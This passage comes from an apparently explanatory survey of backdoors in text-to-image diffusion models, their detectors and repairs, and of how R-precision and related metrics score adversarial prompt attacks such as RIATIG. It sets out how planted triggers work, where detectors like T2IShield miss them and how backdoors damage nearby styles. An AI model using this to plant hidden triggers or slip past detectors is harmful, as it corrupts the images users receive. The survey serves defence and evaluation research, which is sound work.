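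After flagging a prompt, T2IShield searches it for the trigger. It splits the prompt in two, generates a picture from one half, and keeps that half if the picture resembles the one from the full prompt. Otherwise it tries the other half. It repeats this until one token remains, or treats the alarm as false if neither half gives a similar picture. The search reached an F1 score of 86.4%, but took about 39 seconds per prompt on hardware that needed 14 seconds to generate a normal picture.

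The last step edits the model so that it treats the trigger like an empty prompt. Wang and colleagues tried two existing editing methods on 16 triggers. They measured how often the planted content still appeared and how similar the image was to the one the prompt would produce without the trigger.

| Repair | Attack success | Similarity to the proper picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 0.52 |
| UCE, which edits cross-attention | 20% | 0.53 |
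| ReFACT, which edits the text encoder | 1% | 0.85 |

UCE mostly removed the planted content, but the pictures were hardly closer to what the user had asked for. In the example above, the clock would be gone and the bus would still be missing. ReFACT did much better, but its 1% applies to triggers the defender has already located, and any trigger the detector misses keeps working.

### Changing the prompt to break a trigger

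Another defence slightly alters every prompt, without changing the model, in the hope of destroying any trigger the prompt contains. In *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (2024), Chew, Lu and colleagues replaced look-alike characters with Latin ones, swapped some words for synonyms or translations, and added random typing errors. Without the defence, attacks using each of the six triggers they tested succeeded at least 99% of the time. With it, the success rate fell to zero for the four triggers planted in the text encoder or through personalisation, and to 28% and 30% for the two planted in the image generator.

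The FID also improved, for example from 41.4 to 31.3, although the method damages prompts. FID doesn't measure whether each picture matches its prompt, so realistic pictures can score well even when they show the wrong thing.

*PEPPER* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from largely the same team, is less favourable to the method. It compares how several ways of changing the prompt perform against one trigger, a short phrase planted by editing the cross-attention layers.

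| Change to the prompt | Attack success, judged by CLIP | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms for all words | 100% | 48.6 |
| Simple paraphrase | 100% | 11.2 |
| The 2024 method | 63% | 85.1 |
| PEPPER | 1% | 38.0 |

Replacing words with synonyms failed because the backdoor had spread to phrases with similar meanings. Random typing errors were better at breaking the trigger, but they also turned words into other words, such as "cat" into "car", and so spoiled the picture just as they do in the attacks described earlier. They also conflict with spelling repair, since a system that used both would have to correct the prompt and then add new errors.

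PEPPER uses a language model to rewrite the prompt as a description that is far from the original in meaning but would produce a similar picture, with a few harmless details added. A request for a bus might become one for a long red vehicle with rows of windows. The added details help because some backdoors work well only in short prompts. The attack that edits cross-attention failed on longer captions even without a defence.

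PEPPER kept attack success at 17% or less for eight of nine triggers in long captions, again judged by CLIP. For the ninth, an everyday phrase planted in the image generator, the attack still succeeded 81% of the time with PEPPER and 95% with T2IShield. UFID, a detector that generates 15 variations of a prompt and flags it if the pictures stay too similar, stopped this attack completely. The planted target was one fixed image, which produces the kind of similarity UFID checks for. PEPPER's FID was worse than T2IShield's for eight of the nine triggers. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that the backdoor stays in the model, so anyone who uses the model without the rewriter is unprotected.

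Many newer image systems already use a language model to rewrite the prompt. These results suggest that this rewriting may weaken some backdoors by making prompts longer, but can't replace a defence. Rewriting is meant to preserve the user's meaning, and a simple paraphrase that kept the meaning left the attack's success rate at 100%.

### Backdoors with weaker traces

Detectors like T2IShield and UFID depend on regularities that an attacker can try to avoid. By 2025, some backdoors weakened these regularities. Wang and colleagues, who developed T2IShield, tested their earlier detectors on five backdoors. F1 scores were still between 80% and 98% on the two backdoors from their original study, but ranged from 0% to 22% on the other three. The 2024 study of textual perturbations had already found no assimilation in one of the personalisation attacks.

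Wang and colleagues propose a replacement that measures how attention changes during the first few denoising steps, rather than its average. In a normal prompt, attention to the marker at the end of the text changes faster than attention to the other tokens, while in a triggered prompt it changes more slowly. The better of their two versions reached an average F1 of 79.5% over the five backdoors, with 60% to 75% on the three difficult ones. It needs six denoising steps and about 0.4 seconds, compared with 3.2 seconds for T2IShield and 47 for UFID, so a service could stop a suspicious prompt before finishing the picture.

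Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, start from normal behaviour and make no assumption about what a backdoor looks like. They summarise the attention, the latent and the estimated noise at each step $t$ in a list of numbers $r_t$, and train a small model on ordinary prompts to predict the next list, $\hat{r}_{t+1}$. The detector then calculates the error

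$$E_t = \frac{1}{d}\|r_{t+1} - \hat{r}_{t+1}\|^2,$$

where $d$ is the length of the list. It averages this error over short stretches of the denoising process and flags the prompt if the largest average is unusually high. All three kinds of information matter. With only one of them, accuracy on one backdoor was between 59% and 64%, and with all three it was 99%.

Li and colleagues tested each detector on equal numbers of ordinary and triggered prompts, so guessing would give 50%.

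| Detector | Accuracy on five backdoors, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Accuracy on one backdoor, Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| UFID | 53–72% | 42% |
| T2IShield | 73–86% | – |
| NaviT2I | 80–96% | 84% |
| STEDF | 89–99% | – |
| Li and colleagues' method | 97–99% | 91% |

T2IShield did far better in Li and colleagues' tests than in the 2025 tests, even on two of the same backdoors. A badly placed fixed alarm threshold explains part of its failure in the 2025 tests. For one of the three difficult backdoors, the simpler detector had an F1 below 1%, yet it gave triggered prompts the more suspicious score in 94% of comparisons with ordinary ones. The threshold doesn't explain the results for the other two backdoors, which both studies tested. For those, triggered prompts got the more suspicious score in only 50% to 64% of comparisons in the 2025 tests, but about 85% in Li and colleagues' tests.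 The 2025 comparison may have been harder because each ordinary prompt was a triggered prompt with the trigger removed. The triggers and model versions also differed. A defender can't take either set of figures as T2IShield's detection rate on an unfamiliar backdoor.

Even with 98% accuracy, the detector could raise mostly false alarms in daily use, where triggers are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 contained a trigger and the detector wrongly flagged 2% of the rest, it would raise about 20 false alarms for every real one. The method also needs access to the model's internals and a set of ordinary prompts on which the model behaves normally. If the poisoning affects everyday requests, some of those examples of normal behaviour may be wrong.

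### Damage without the trigger

All these detectors look for a trigger in the prompt. Chen and Zhu tested how a backdoor affects a model's response to prompts without a trigger. They used the method from *Rickrolling the Artist* to tie a trigger to black-and-white photography, then asked the altered model for black-and-white pictures in plain words. Some came out in colour because the backdoor had damaged the model's ability to produce that style from an ordinary description.

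To measure such damage, Chen and Zhu compared the embeddings that the clean and the backdoored encoder give to the same prompt $x$:

$$\text{drift}(x) = 1 - \cos(f_{\text{clean}}(x), f_{\text{backdoored}}(x)).$$

A drift of 0 means the direction of the embedding has not changed. Drift was calculated for 120 trigger-free prompts related to the target and 120 unrelated ones. The average drift was 9.4 times as large for the related prompts as for the unrelated ones when the backdoor targeted black-and-white photography, 3.2 times as large when it targeted blurred pictures, and 1.5 times as large when it targeted dogs.

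They explain this by the conflict between the training's two penalties, one for triggered prompts and one for ordinary ones. The target's own embedding hardly moves, but the space around it has to stretch to take in the triggered prompts. If $x_0$ is the target, $x_0+\delta$ a prompt with a similar meaning, and $\Delta f$ the change in the embedding, then approximately

$$\Delta f(x_0+\delta) \approx \Delta f(x_0) + J\,\delta.$$

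The first term on the right is small. The matrix $J$ describes how quickly the change grows with distance from the target, and the change grew faster near the black-and-white target than in comparable places. A prompt for a "grayscale" picture can therefore shift more than the target itself.

The damage also showed in the images. Chen and Zhu generated pairs of images from the two models, using the same starting noise, and scored them with a clean copy of CLIP. For the black-and-white backdoor, scores fell significantly more for prompts related to the target than for unrelated ones, and some fell by as much as a third. For the dog backdoor, there was no significant difference on average (p = 0.83). Chen and Zhu point to larger losses among its worst-affected prompts, but that evidence is weak. At the 5% mark, related prompts had lost 0.026 and unrelated ones 0.023, and at the 1% mark the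 unrelated ones had lost slightly more. A backdoor planted with Textual Inversion, which doesn't retrain the encoder, caused hardly any damage. The damage therefore seems serious for styles planted by retraining an encoder, but is so far unproven for objects.

Earlier studies reported that backdoored models remain almost as good as clean ones on ordinary prompts. This can be true even if a backdoored model does worse on requests for the target style, because few general captions ask for that style. If one caption in 100 asks for a black-and-white picture, and the CLIP score on those captions drops from 0.30 to 0.20, the overall average only drops from 0.300 to 0.299.

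A test that counts only how often the trigger works misses this damage, and it can make an incomplete repair look complete. If a defender edits the model until the trigger does nothing, attack success drops to zero, but Chen and Zhu argue that the distortion around the target stays because the edit changes only how the encoder treats the trigger. They did not measure this on a repaired model. They suggest retraining the encoder to agree with a clean one on a wide range of prompts. A defender who has a clean encoder could simply use that one instead, unless the suspect encoder has had other training worth keeping.

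A defender could also use drift as a warning sign, because measuring it requires a clean copy of the encoder but no knowledge of the trigger. The defender would have to compare the two encoders on many styles and subjects, because the damage is concentrated around the attacker's target, which the defender doesn't know. Low drift would not rule out a backdoor, because the dog backdoor and Textual Inversion produced so little of it.

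## How R-precision is computed and used to score an attack

To test an attack that should make a model draw a clock instead of a bus, each image has to be checked for a clock. People can do this for a few dozen images, but a large test needs an automatic method. A CLIP score alone is awkward for this because it needs a pass mark, and it isn't obvious whether 0.25, for example, should count as a match. R-precision doesn't need a pass mark. A retrieval model ranks a set of candidate texts by how well they fit the image, and R-precision measures whether the right text comes first.

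### The definition from information retrieval

R-precision was originally a measure for search engines. Suppose a collection contains $R$ documents that are relevant to a query. The evaluator looks at the top $R$ results and counts how many are relevant, $r$. Then

$$\text{R-precision} = \frac{r}{R}.$$

If 8 documents are relevant and 6 of them appear among the top 8 results, R-precision is 6/8 = 0.75.

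R-precision uses a cut-off that depends on the query, whereas "precision at $k$" always uses the same number of results. As Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results* points out, if only 8 documents are relevant, even a perfect search engine has a precision at 20 of 8/20 = 0.4. Its R-precision is 1. This makes R-precision more suitable for averaging over queries with different numbers of relevant documents.

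### From documents to image descriptions

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *AttnGAN*, adapted the measure to generated images. They had built a GAN that draws from descriptions, and the usual measure of image quality at the time, the Inception Score, could not tell them whether an image matched its text. Their test has five steps:

1. The model generates an image from a description that it did not see in training.
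2. The evaluator mixes the true description with 99 randomly chosen descriptions that don't match. These are the distractors.
3. An image encoder and a text encoder turn the image and the 100 texts into embeddings.
4. The evaluator ranks the texts by their cosine similarity to the image.
5. The image scores 1 if the true description comes first, and 0 otherwise.

Only one text is right, so $R = 1$ and $r$ is either 0 or 1. The model's R-precision is the average over many images, here 30,000. The final models reached 85.5% on MS-COCO descriptions and 67.8% on descriptions of birds. The bird test was probably harder in one respect, because the distractors presumably described birds too.

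R-precision measured something that the Inception Score missed. Xu and colleagues trained several versions of the bird model, each with more weight on the part of the training that rewards a match between image and text. Between the lowest and highest weights, R-precision rose from 16.6% to 63.9%, while the Inception Score rose only from 4.19 to 4.29. The rise in R-precision may overstate the improvement, though, because the encoders that ranked the descriptions had also supplied the reward.

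### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator tests four images, each against its true description and 99 distractors. The cosine similarities in this table are invented.

| Image made from | True description | Three best distractors | Rank of true description | R-precision | In the top three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a clock on a tower" | 0.31 | 0.24, 0.22, 0.21 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| "a bus in the rain" | 0.27 | 0.29, 0.25, 0.22 | 2 | 0 | Yes |
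| "a dog on a sofa" | 0.22 | 0.21, 0.20, 0.19 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| "a pizza on a table" | 0.18 | 0.26, 0.24, 0.23 | 4 or lower | 0 | No |

The true description ranks first for two of the four images, so R-precision is 2/4 = 50%. It ranks in the top three for three of the four images, or 75%.

Only the order of the similarity scores matters. The bus picture fails with a similarity of 0.27 because one distractor, perhaps a caption about a lorry on a wet road, scores 0.29. The dog picture passes with only 0.22 because no other caption fits it better. The bus picture gets the same zero as the pizza picture, although it came much closer to passing.

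### Chance and the number of candidates

If the retrieval model ranked 100 texts at random, the right one would come first 1% of the time and be in the top three 3% of the time. A good retrieval model should produce the same rates when the picture has nothing to do with the right text, because that text is then just one of 100 unrelated ones. This assumes that the evaluator drew it from the same collection as the distractors.

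Attack studies often make only ten attempts. In that many, chance alone would produce at least one first place about 10% of the time and at least one top-three place about 26% of the time, so a single success is weak evidence that the attack works. Chance would produce two or more first places only about 0.4% of the time.

The number of distractors also has a large effect on the score. Suppose each distractor has a probability $p$ of beating the true text, independently of the others. With $n$ distractors, the true text comes first with probability

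$$(1-p)^n.$$

For $p$ = 1%, this gives:

| Distractors | True text comes first |
|---|---|
| 9 | 91% |
| 99 | 37% |
| 999 | 0.004% |

The images and the retrieval model are equally good in all three rows. A paper that reports 91% with ten candidates may therefore have worse images than one that reports 80% with a hundred. A score of 90% with 99 distractors means that each distractor outranks the correct candidate only about 0.1% of the time.

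Real distractors are not independent, so the actual drop is usually less steep. In *VSE++* (2017), a paper on matching photographs with captions, the same model ranked a correct caption first for 64.6% of photographs when the candidates came from 1,000 images, and for 41.3% when they came from 5,000. With five times as many wrong captions, the formula predicts 0.646⁵, or about 11%. The actual drop is probably smaller because some photographs are much easier to match than others. A correct caption for a photograph of a giraffe in a kitchen will rank above almost any number of wrong ones, while a correct caption for a plain street scene may rank below one of the first hundred.

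### What a high score means in a targeted attack

In the original test, the correct text is the prompt, so a high score means the model draws what the user asks for. In a test of a targeted attack, the correct text is the target description, so a high score means the images show what the attacker wanted, regardless of what the prompt appears to describe.

Take a prompt that reads like a request for a bus, written by an attacker who wants a clock. With a perfect retrieval model, the scores would be:

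| The picture shows | Prompt as the right text | Target description as the right text |
|---|---|---|
| A bus | 1 | 0 |
| A clock | 0 | 1 |
| A tree | 0 | 0 |

An untargeted attack has no target description, so the evaluator would use the original description as the right text and count a low R-precision as success. The tree would then be a success, although it is a failure for the attacker who wanted a clock.

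When the target description counts as the correct text, the ranking doesn't use the prompt, so the evaluator needs to check separately that the prompt doesn't reveal the target.

### "R-1" and "R-3"

Liu and colleagues used R-precision in this way to evaluate RIATIG, the evolutionary search for adversarial prompts. They ranked one target description against 99 random ones and reported R-1 and R-3. R-1 is R-precision as Xu and colleagues defined it for images. R-3 counts an attack as successful if the target description ranks in the top three.

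R-3 would be clearer if it were called top-three accuracy, because it isn't R-precision in the original sense. In the original definition, $R$ is the number of right texts, and here there is only one. If $R$ were 3, there would be three right texts, and an image could score 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Retrieval research usually writes R-3 as R@3, where the R stands for "recall".

MS-COCO has five captions for each photograph, so it would allow a real R-precision with a larger $R$. An evaluator could include all five captions of the target photograph among the candidates and count how many rank in the top five. The score would then depend less on how any one caption describes the scene.

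### The retrieval model behind RIATIG's scores

Liu and colleagues ranked the texts with ViLT. In *ViLT*, Kim, Son and Kim (2021) describe a single transformer that takes in text tokens and small image patches together, so it can relate individual words to parts of the picture. A final layer scores how well the text and image match, without using cosine similarity. In training, they replaced the image with a wrong one half of the time, and the network learned to detect the mismatch. For retrieval, they trained it further to prefer the right text over 15 random ones.

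R-precision is calculated the same way with any model that can rank the texts, but the amount of computation differs. With separate encoders, the evaluator embeds each image and each text once, then compares the embeddings. ViLT has to process every image-text pair, so ranking 100 texts takes 100 runs per image.

Kim and colleagues give a reason to accept this drawback. On a yes-or-no task about pairs of images, a classifier that combined CLIP's separate embeddings of image and text got 51% right, barely better than guessing, while ViLT got about 75%. On real MS-COCO photographs, ViLT ranked a correct caption first about 62% of the time when the candidates came from 5,000 images, which is a far harder test than one with only 100 candidates.

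ViLT also gives a more independent measure of RIATIG's results than CLIP would, because RIATIG's search relies on CLIP and does not use ViLT.

### RIATIG's scores

Liu and colleagues made ten attempts on each of six models, each time drawing a target image and an unrelated starting text at random from MS-COCO. They later ran 50 more attempts on two of the models, each with a different starting text and target. The intervals in the table are calculated from their counts by a method explained below.

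| Model | Target description first | Exact 95% interval | Target description in top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnGAN | 8/10 | 44–97% | 9/10 |
| DM-GAN | 8/10 | 44–97% | 10/10 |
| DF-GAN | 9/10 | 55–100% | 10/10 |
| DALL·E mini | 9/10 | 55–100% | 10/10 |
| DALL·E 2 | 10/10 | 69–100% | 10/10 |
| Imagen, community version | 10/10 | 69–100% | 10/10 |
| DF-GAN, larger run | 42/50 | 71–93% | 46/50 |
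| DALL·E mini, larger run | 45/50 | 78–97% | 47/50 |

All of these scores are far above the chance levels of 1% and 3%. OpenAI had not released the original DALL·E and Google had not released Imagen, so the tests used DALL·E mini and a community version of Imagen instead. The 10/10 for Imagen therefore applies to the community version, not Google's own system.

The older GANs would probably not have scored 100% even without an attack. With ordinary MS-COCO captions as prompts, AttnGAN has an R-precision of 85.5% and DM-GAN 88.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that limited image quality explains why some attacks on these models did not rank first. Those two figures come from a different retrieval model, so the comparison is rough, but 8/10 may be close to the best an attack on AttnGAN could achieve.

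Liu and colleagues also checked whether the attacks had succeeded only because of lucky starting noise. They gave each adversarial prompt to DALL·E mini, DALL·E 2 and the community Imagen ten times, and the target description ranked in the top three every time. They report only the top-three figure for this test, so we don't know how often the description ranked first.

### How much ten attempts can show

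Ten successes in ten attempts do not show that an attack always works. An exact 95% interval, also called a Clopper-Pearson interval, gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For $s$ successes in $N$ attempts, the lower end is the rate $\theta$ that satisfies

$$\sum_{k=s}^{N}\binom{N}{k}\theta^k(1-\theta)^{N-k} = 0.025.$$

The left side is the probability of getting at least $s$ successes if the true rate is $\theta$. The upper end is the rate at which $s$ or fewer successes would have a probability of 2.5%. For 10/10, the sum has only one term, so the equation becomes $\theta^{10} = 0.025$, which gives a lower end of $\theta = 0.69$. The upper end is 100%. An attack that works 69% of the time would succeed ten times in a row in one test out of 40.

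The more familiar formula for error bars fails on samples this small. It takes the observed rate $\hat\theta$ and adds and subtracts

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)}{N}}.$$

The 95% interval based on the central limit theorem (CLT) has zero width for a score of 10/10, which wrongly implies that ten attempts leave no uncertainty. For 9/10, it runs from 71% to 109%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against using this formula in tests of language models, and the same mathematics applies here. Even with 100 test questions, their simulated 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

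Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval to the exact one, because exact intervals tend to be wider than necessary. The choice makes little difference to these results. For 10/10, the Wilson interval is 72% to 100% and the exact interval is 69% to 100%. For 45/50, the Wilson interval is 79% to 96% and the exact interval is 78% to 97%.

The intervals for the six models overlap so much that the small tests can't show which model is easiest to attack. The larger runs of 50 suggest that the true rate on DALL·E mini is at least 78%, whereas the 9/10 from the first test is compatible with any rate from 55% upwards.

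In another experiment, Liu and colleagues repeated the search ten times with different target images that had the same meaning. On average, 9.2 out of 10 attempts succeeded on DF-GAN and 9.7 on DALL·E mini, with standard deviations of 0.42 and 0.48. This is good evidence that the choice of target image hardly matters. But the runs don't count as 100 independent attempts on each model, because the targets had the same meaning across runs.

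These intervals account only for chance variation from the small sample. If ViLT misjudges pictures, or if random MS-COCO captions make the test too easy, the true rate could lie outside the intervals.

### Comparison with earlier methods

Liu and colleagues ran five earlier methods on the three larger models, again with ten attempts each. The table shows how often the target description ranked first.

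| Method | DALL·E mini | DALL·E 2 | Imagen, community version |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIATIG | 9/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Joined pieces of foreign words (Millière) | 8/10 | 9/10 | 6/10 |
| Invented words that resemble real ones (Millière) | 6/10 | 7/10 | 4/10 |
| Gibberish copied from images (Daras and Dimakis) | 3/10 | 4/10 | 2/10 |
| Look-alike characters (Struppek and colleagues) | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
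| TextFooler | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |

Made-up words scored surprisingly well. Even their lowest result, 2/10, has an exact confidence interval of 3% to 56%, entirely above the 1% expected by chance.

RIATIG's lead over the joined foreign words is less certain than it looks in the table. On DALL·E mini, RIATIG succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts and the joined words in 8, a negligible difference. On the community Imagen, the scores were 10 and 6, but two equally good methods would differ by at least this much about 9% of the time (exact test, p = 0.09). Over all three models, RIATIG succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts and the joined words in 23, which is a borderline result (p = 0.05). RIATIG has a clearer advantage in its prompts, which are more fluent and less similar to the target description.

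Random edits, which never succeeded on DALL·E mini, also did badly on DF-GAN. The target text ranked first in 9 of 10 attempts with RIATIG's guided edits but in only 1 of 10 with random edits, too large a difference to attribute to chance (p = 0.001). On DM-GAN, it ranked first in 8 of 10 attempts with guided edits and 7 of 10 with random edits, which is no evidence of a difference with so few attempts.

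Both methods in the last two rows are untargeted, so their zeros don't mean that they failed at what they were designed for. TextFooler's developers made it to mislead text classifiers. Liu and colleagues guided it with their image similarity score, but say that neither method adapts easily to a chosen target. If a method doesn't steer towards the target, the target description should come first about 1% of the time, so 0/10 is the most likely result. Both methods might still have stopped every picture from matching its original description. To find out, one would have to use that description as the right text.

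The later papers *UPAM* (2024) and its extended version by Peng, Ke and colleagues (2025), *Unified Prompt Attack Against Text-to-Image Generation Models*, also score an attempt as 0 if the system returns no image. A low R-precision in these papers can therefore reflect refusals, mismatched images or both.

### The column headed "semantic distance"

Since R-precision ignores the prompt, Liu and colleagues also measured how close each adversarial prompt was to the target description. They label this column "semantic distance" in their results tables and mark lower values as better, even though an attacker wants a large distance between the two texts.

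The column reports the cosine similarity of the two texts according to a separate sentence encoder, not the distance that RIATIG's search uses. Taking the label literally and reading the values as distances reverses the result. RIATIG's value for DALL·E 2 is 0.27. If this were a distance, the similarity would be 0.73, and the prompt would seem close to a paraphrase of the target. A similarity of 0.27 means that the texts have much less in common.

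The similarity column shows how close each prompt was to the target description, which R-precision does not measure. RIATIG's prompts had average similarities between 0.23 and 0.34 on the six models. The joined foreign words scored between 0.39 and 0.46, so their good R-precision came with prompts that were closer to the target description. Look-alike characters had the lowest similarities, 0.06 to 0.09, but they never produced the target, so these low scores are not a success. A prompt about a bus is naturally unlike "a clock", and the low similarity only counts in the attacker's favour if the picture shows a clock.

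## What R-precision leaves out

R-precision can score generated images higher than real photographs, even though one would expect a photograph to match its own caption better. Hinz, Heinrich and Wermter (2019), in *Semantic Object Accuracy for Generative Text-to-Image Synthesis*, measured R-precision on MS-COCO by ranking each image's true caption against 99 random ones. The true caption came first for 68.58% of the photographs and 91.87% of the images from DM-GAN, a 2019 GAN that RIATIG later attacked.

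They also ran an object detector, a program that finds and names the objects in a picture. Averaged over the different kinds of object, it found the object named in the caption in 74.97% of the photographs but only 33.44% of DM-GAN's images. The other GANs show the same pattern:

| Images | R-precision | Named object found |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 68.6% | 75.0% |
| AttnGAN | 83.8% | 25.9% |
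| Obj-GAN | 87.8% | 27.1% |
| OP-GAN (Hinz and colleagues' own model) | 89.0% | 35.9% |
| DM-GAN | 91.9% | 33.4% |

### Semantic Object Accuracy

Hinz and colleagues call the detector test Semantic Object Accuracy (SOA). They searched the MS-COCO captions for words that imply one of the collection's 80 object classes, such as "bus" or "pizza". This takes some care, since an earlier test of this kind expected a dog in pictures of hot dogs. They generated three images from most captions and ran a detector called YOLOv3 on each. For each class, they calculated the share of images in which the detector found the object that should be there. If these shares are $p_1$ to $p_{80}$, the class average is

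$$\text{SOA-C} = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_{80}}{80}.$$

A second version, SOA-I, averages over all images, so common objects count for more. Suppose there are only two classes, and the detector finds a bus in 80 of 100 bus pictures and a toaster in 1 of 10 toaster pictures. SOA-C is then (80% + 10%)/2 = 45%, while SOA-I is 81/110, or about 74%.

SOA ignores objects that the caption doesn't mention. If an attack is meant to replace a bus with a clock, SOA can measure whether the clock appears, but a bus beside it would not lower the score. YOLOv3 also relies heavily on texture, and it labelled some striped blobs as zebras although they had no recognisable head or legs. DM-GAN's 33% therefore probably overstates how often a person would recognise the object, which makes its high R-precision even harder to explain.

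### Training and testing with the same encoders

Hinz and colleagues suspected that the choice of retrieval model had raised the scores. To compute R-precision, they used the image and text encoders that Xu and colleagues had built for AttnGAN. Many GANs of the time, including DM-GAN, also used these encoders during training, to reward images that matched their captions. Training had therefore already pushed the images towards a high R-precision.

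The training task is also very similar to the test. Part of the reward that Xu and colleagues used depends, as in CLIP's training, on how far the right description's cosine similarity to the image exceeds that of the 49 wrong descriptions in each batch. R-precision checks whether the same similarity is higher for the right description than for 99 others.

Xu and colleagues' results on bird pictures, mentioned earlier, fit this explanation. R-precision rose steeply with the weight of the reward, while the Inception Score hardly changed:

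| Weight of the reward | R-precision | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16.55% | 4.19 |
| 1 | 34.96% | 4.35 |
| 5 | 58.65% | 4.35 |
| 10 | 63.87% | 4.29 |

Some of the rise probably occurred because the images matched their descriptions better, as Xu and colleagues concluded, but measuring how much would require a retrieval model that was not used in the training.

Hinz and colleagues noticed one way an image might score well with the encoders without showing the right objects. The GANs tended to fill the whole picture with a colour suggested by one word of the caption: white for "snow" or "ski", blue for "surf" or "beach", green for "grass". In photographs, people or animals often hide much of the background. They offer this as a likely explanation but did not test it, for example by retraining a GAN without the reward.

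### What people preferred

Hinz and colleagues asked 200 people which of five images, each from a different GAN, best depicted a given caption. The participants made 10,000 choices, covering 5,000 captions.

| GAN | Chosen as best | Rank by R-precision | Rank by SOA-C | Rank by FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OP-GAN | 25.2% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| DM-GAN | 22.4% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Obj-GAN | 21.0% | 3 | 3 | 5 |
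| AttnGAN | 16.8% | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| AttnGAN with an added object component | 14.7% | 5 | 5 | 4 |

R-precision ranked DM-GAN first, whereas people preferred OP-GAN, but the two rankings otherwise agree. Hinz and colleagues name SOA and FID as the best predictors of people's choices. SOA-C matched the human ranking exactly, but FID ranked Obj-GAN last when people ranked it third, so R-precision came closer to the human ranking than FID.

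R-precision can therefore be useful for comparing similar generators even if its absolute values are misleading. Several of these GANs build on AttnGAN and were trained with the same reward, so the bias may have largely cancelled out. The study did not include photographs, where R-precision had been most clearly wrong.

### Easy and hard distractors

An image can also score well on R-precision without showing what its caption describes, because it only has to match that caption better than 99 random ones. This weakness would remain even if the generator and the retrieval model had nothing in common. Hinz and colleagues give the example of the caption "a person stands on a snowy hill". If none of the random captions mentions snow or a person, a completely white image may be enough to put the true caption first, because captions about giraffes, cars and bedrooms fit it even less.

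A distractor that is almost identical to the true caption changes the result. The similarities in this table are invented:

| Candidate text | Similarity to a white image |
|---|---|
| "a person stands on a snowy hill" (true) | 0.24 |
| "a giraffe next to a parked car" | 0.14 |
| "a bedroom with a blue lamp" | 0.13 |
| "an empty snowy hill" (hard distractor) | 0.27 |

Without the last row, the image scores 1. With it, the image scores 0, because the missing person now matters.

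A single hard distractor can lower R-precision more than hundreds of easy ones. If each of 99 random captions has a 0.1% chance of beating the true one, independently of the others, the true caption comes first 91% of the time. Adding one caption that beats the true one half the time lowers R-precision to 45%. The evaluator would need to add about 700 random captions to get the same drop.

However, hard distractors require a better retrieval model. If the model can't distinguish "a person on a snowy hill" from "an empty snowy hill", it will choose between them more or less at random, and even a perfect picture will fail about half the time.

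### CLIP-R-Precision

Park, Azadi and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmark for Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis*, kept the R-precision calculation but replaced the AttnGAN encoders with CLIP. They fine-tuned CLIP on captioned pictures of birds and flowers, then used it to test three GANs. Two had been trained with the AttnGAN encoders, and the third, DF-GAN, had not.

| GAN | Trained with the AttnGAN encoders? | Birds, AttnGAN encoders | Birds, CLIP | Flowers, AttnGAN encoders | Flowers, CLIP |
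|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DM-GAN | Yes | 64.6% | 53.5% | 61.2% | 49.1% |
| ControlGAN | Yes | 56.4% | 39.5% | 56.1% | 33.2% |
| DF-GAN | No | 32.8% | 29.1% | 41.5% | 43.5% |

With CLIP as the retrieval model, DM-GAN and ControlGAN lost between 11 and 23 points. DF-GAN lost about 4 on birds and gained 2 on flowers, where it overtook ControlGAN. This comparison, which Xu and colleagues' results lacked, is good evidence that shared encoders inflate the score. DM-GAN still came first on both sets, so the shared encoders don't fully explain its lead.

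Park and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the GANs could combine familiar words in new ways. They removed pairs such as "blue beak" from the training captions but kept captions that mentioned other blue things or other beaks. They then swapped the removed pairs into ordinary captions, so that "a bird with red beak" became "a bird with blue beak". When the swaps changed the birds' colours, DM-GAN's CLIP-R-Precision fell from 53.5% to 42.1%, but its FID, which measures how realistic the images look, barely changed (14.38 and 14.31).

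The other 99 captions in this test were still random. For a harder test, Park and colleagues showed people one DM-GAN image with both the original and the swapped caption, and asked which matched better. Five people judged each image. Park and colleagues then checked how often each retrieval model made the same choice as the people, and how often one person agreed with the other four.

| Difference between the captions | CLIP and people | AttnGAN encoders and people | One person and the others |
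|---|---|---|---|
| Bird colours | 56% | 55% | 82% |
| Bird shapes | 52% | 53% | 70% |
| Flower colours | 65% | 52% | 80% |
| Flower shapes | 52% | 48% | 69% |

A retrieval model that chose at random would score about 50%, and since each row covers about 200 images, it could reach 57% by luck. Only CLIP's result on flower colours is clearly better than that. Park and colleagues conclude that CLIP agrees with people better than the AttnGAN encoders do, but that conclusion rests mostly on one of the four sets. They acknowledge that both are far from perfect.

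CLIP-R-Precision largely removes the advantage of training with the AttnGAN encoders. But this version of CLIP can't reliably tell the true caption from distractors that differ by one adjective, which people can do, at least for colours.

### TISE

In *TISE*, Dinh, Nguyen and Hua (2021) also switched to CLIP, this time on MS-COCO, and included photographs. The table compares the results with ratings from 40 people, who scored images for 50 captions on how natural the images looked and how well they fitted the captions.

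| Images | R-precision, AttnGAN encoders | R-precision, CLIP | Rating by people (maximum 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackGAN | 72.0% | 38.5% | 28.5 |
| AttnGAN | 83.8% | 50.9% | 37.4 |
| DM-GAN | 92.2% | 65.9% | 41.5 |
| CPGAN | 93.6% | 70.4% | 43.7 |
| AttnGAN++ (Dinh and colleagues' own model) | 96.4% | 73.4% | 45.0 |
| Photographs | 67.4% | 83.7% | 99.8 |

With CLIP, the photographs moved from last place to first. The order of the five GANs is the same in all three columns, so the old encoders had ranked the GANs correctly and were wrong only about the photographs. The sizes of the gaps are still misleading. People rated the photographs more than twice as high as the best GAN's images, but with CLIP the photographs' R-precision is only about 10 points higher. Part of the reason is that people also rated naturalness, which R-precision doesn't measure.

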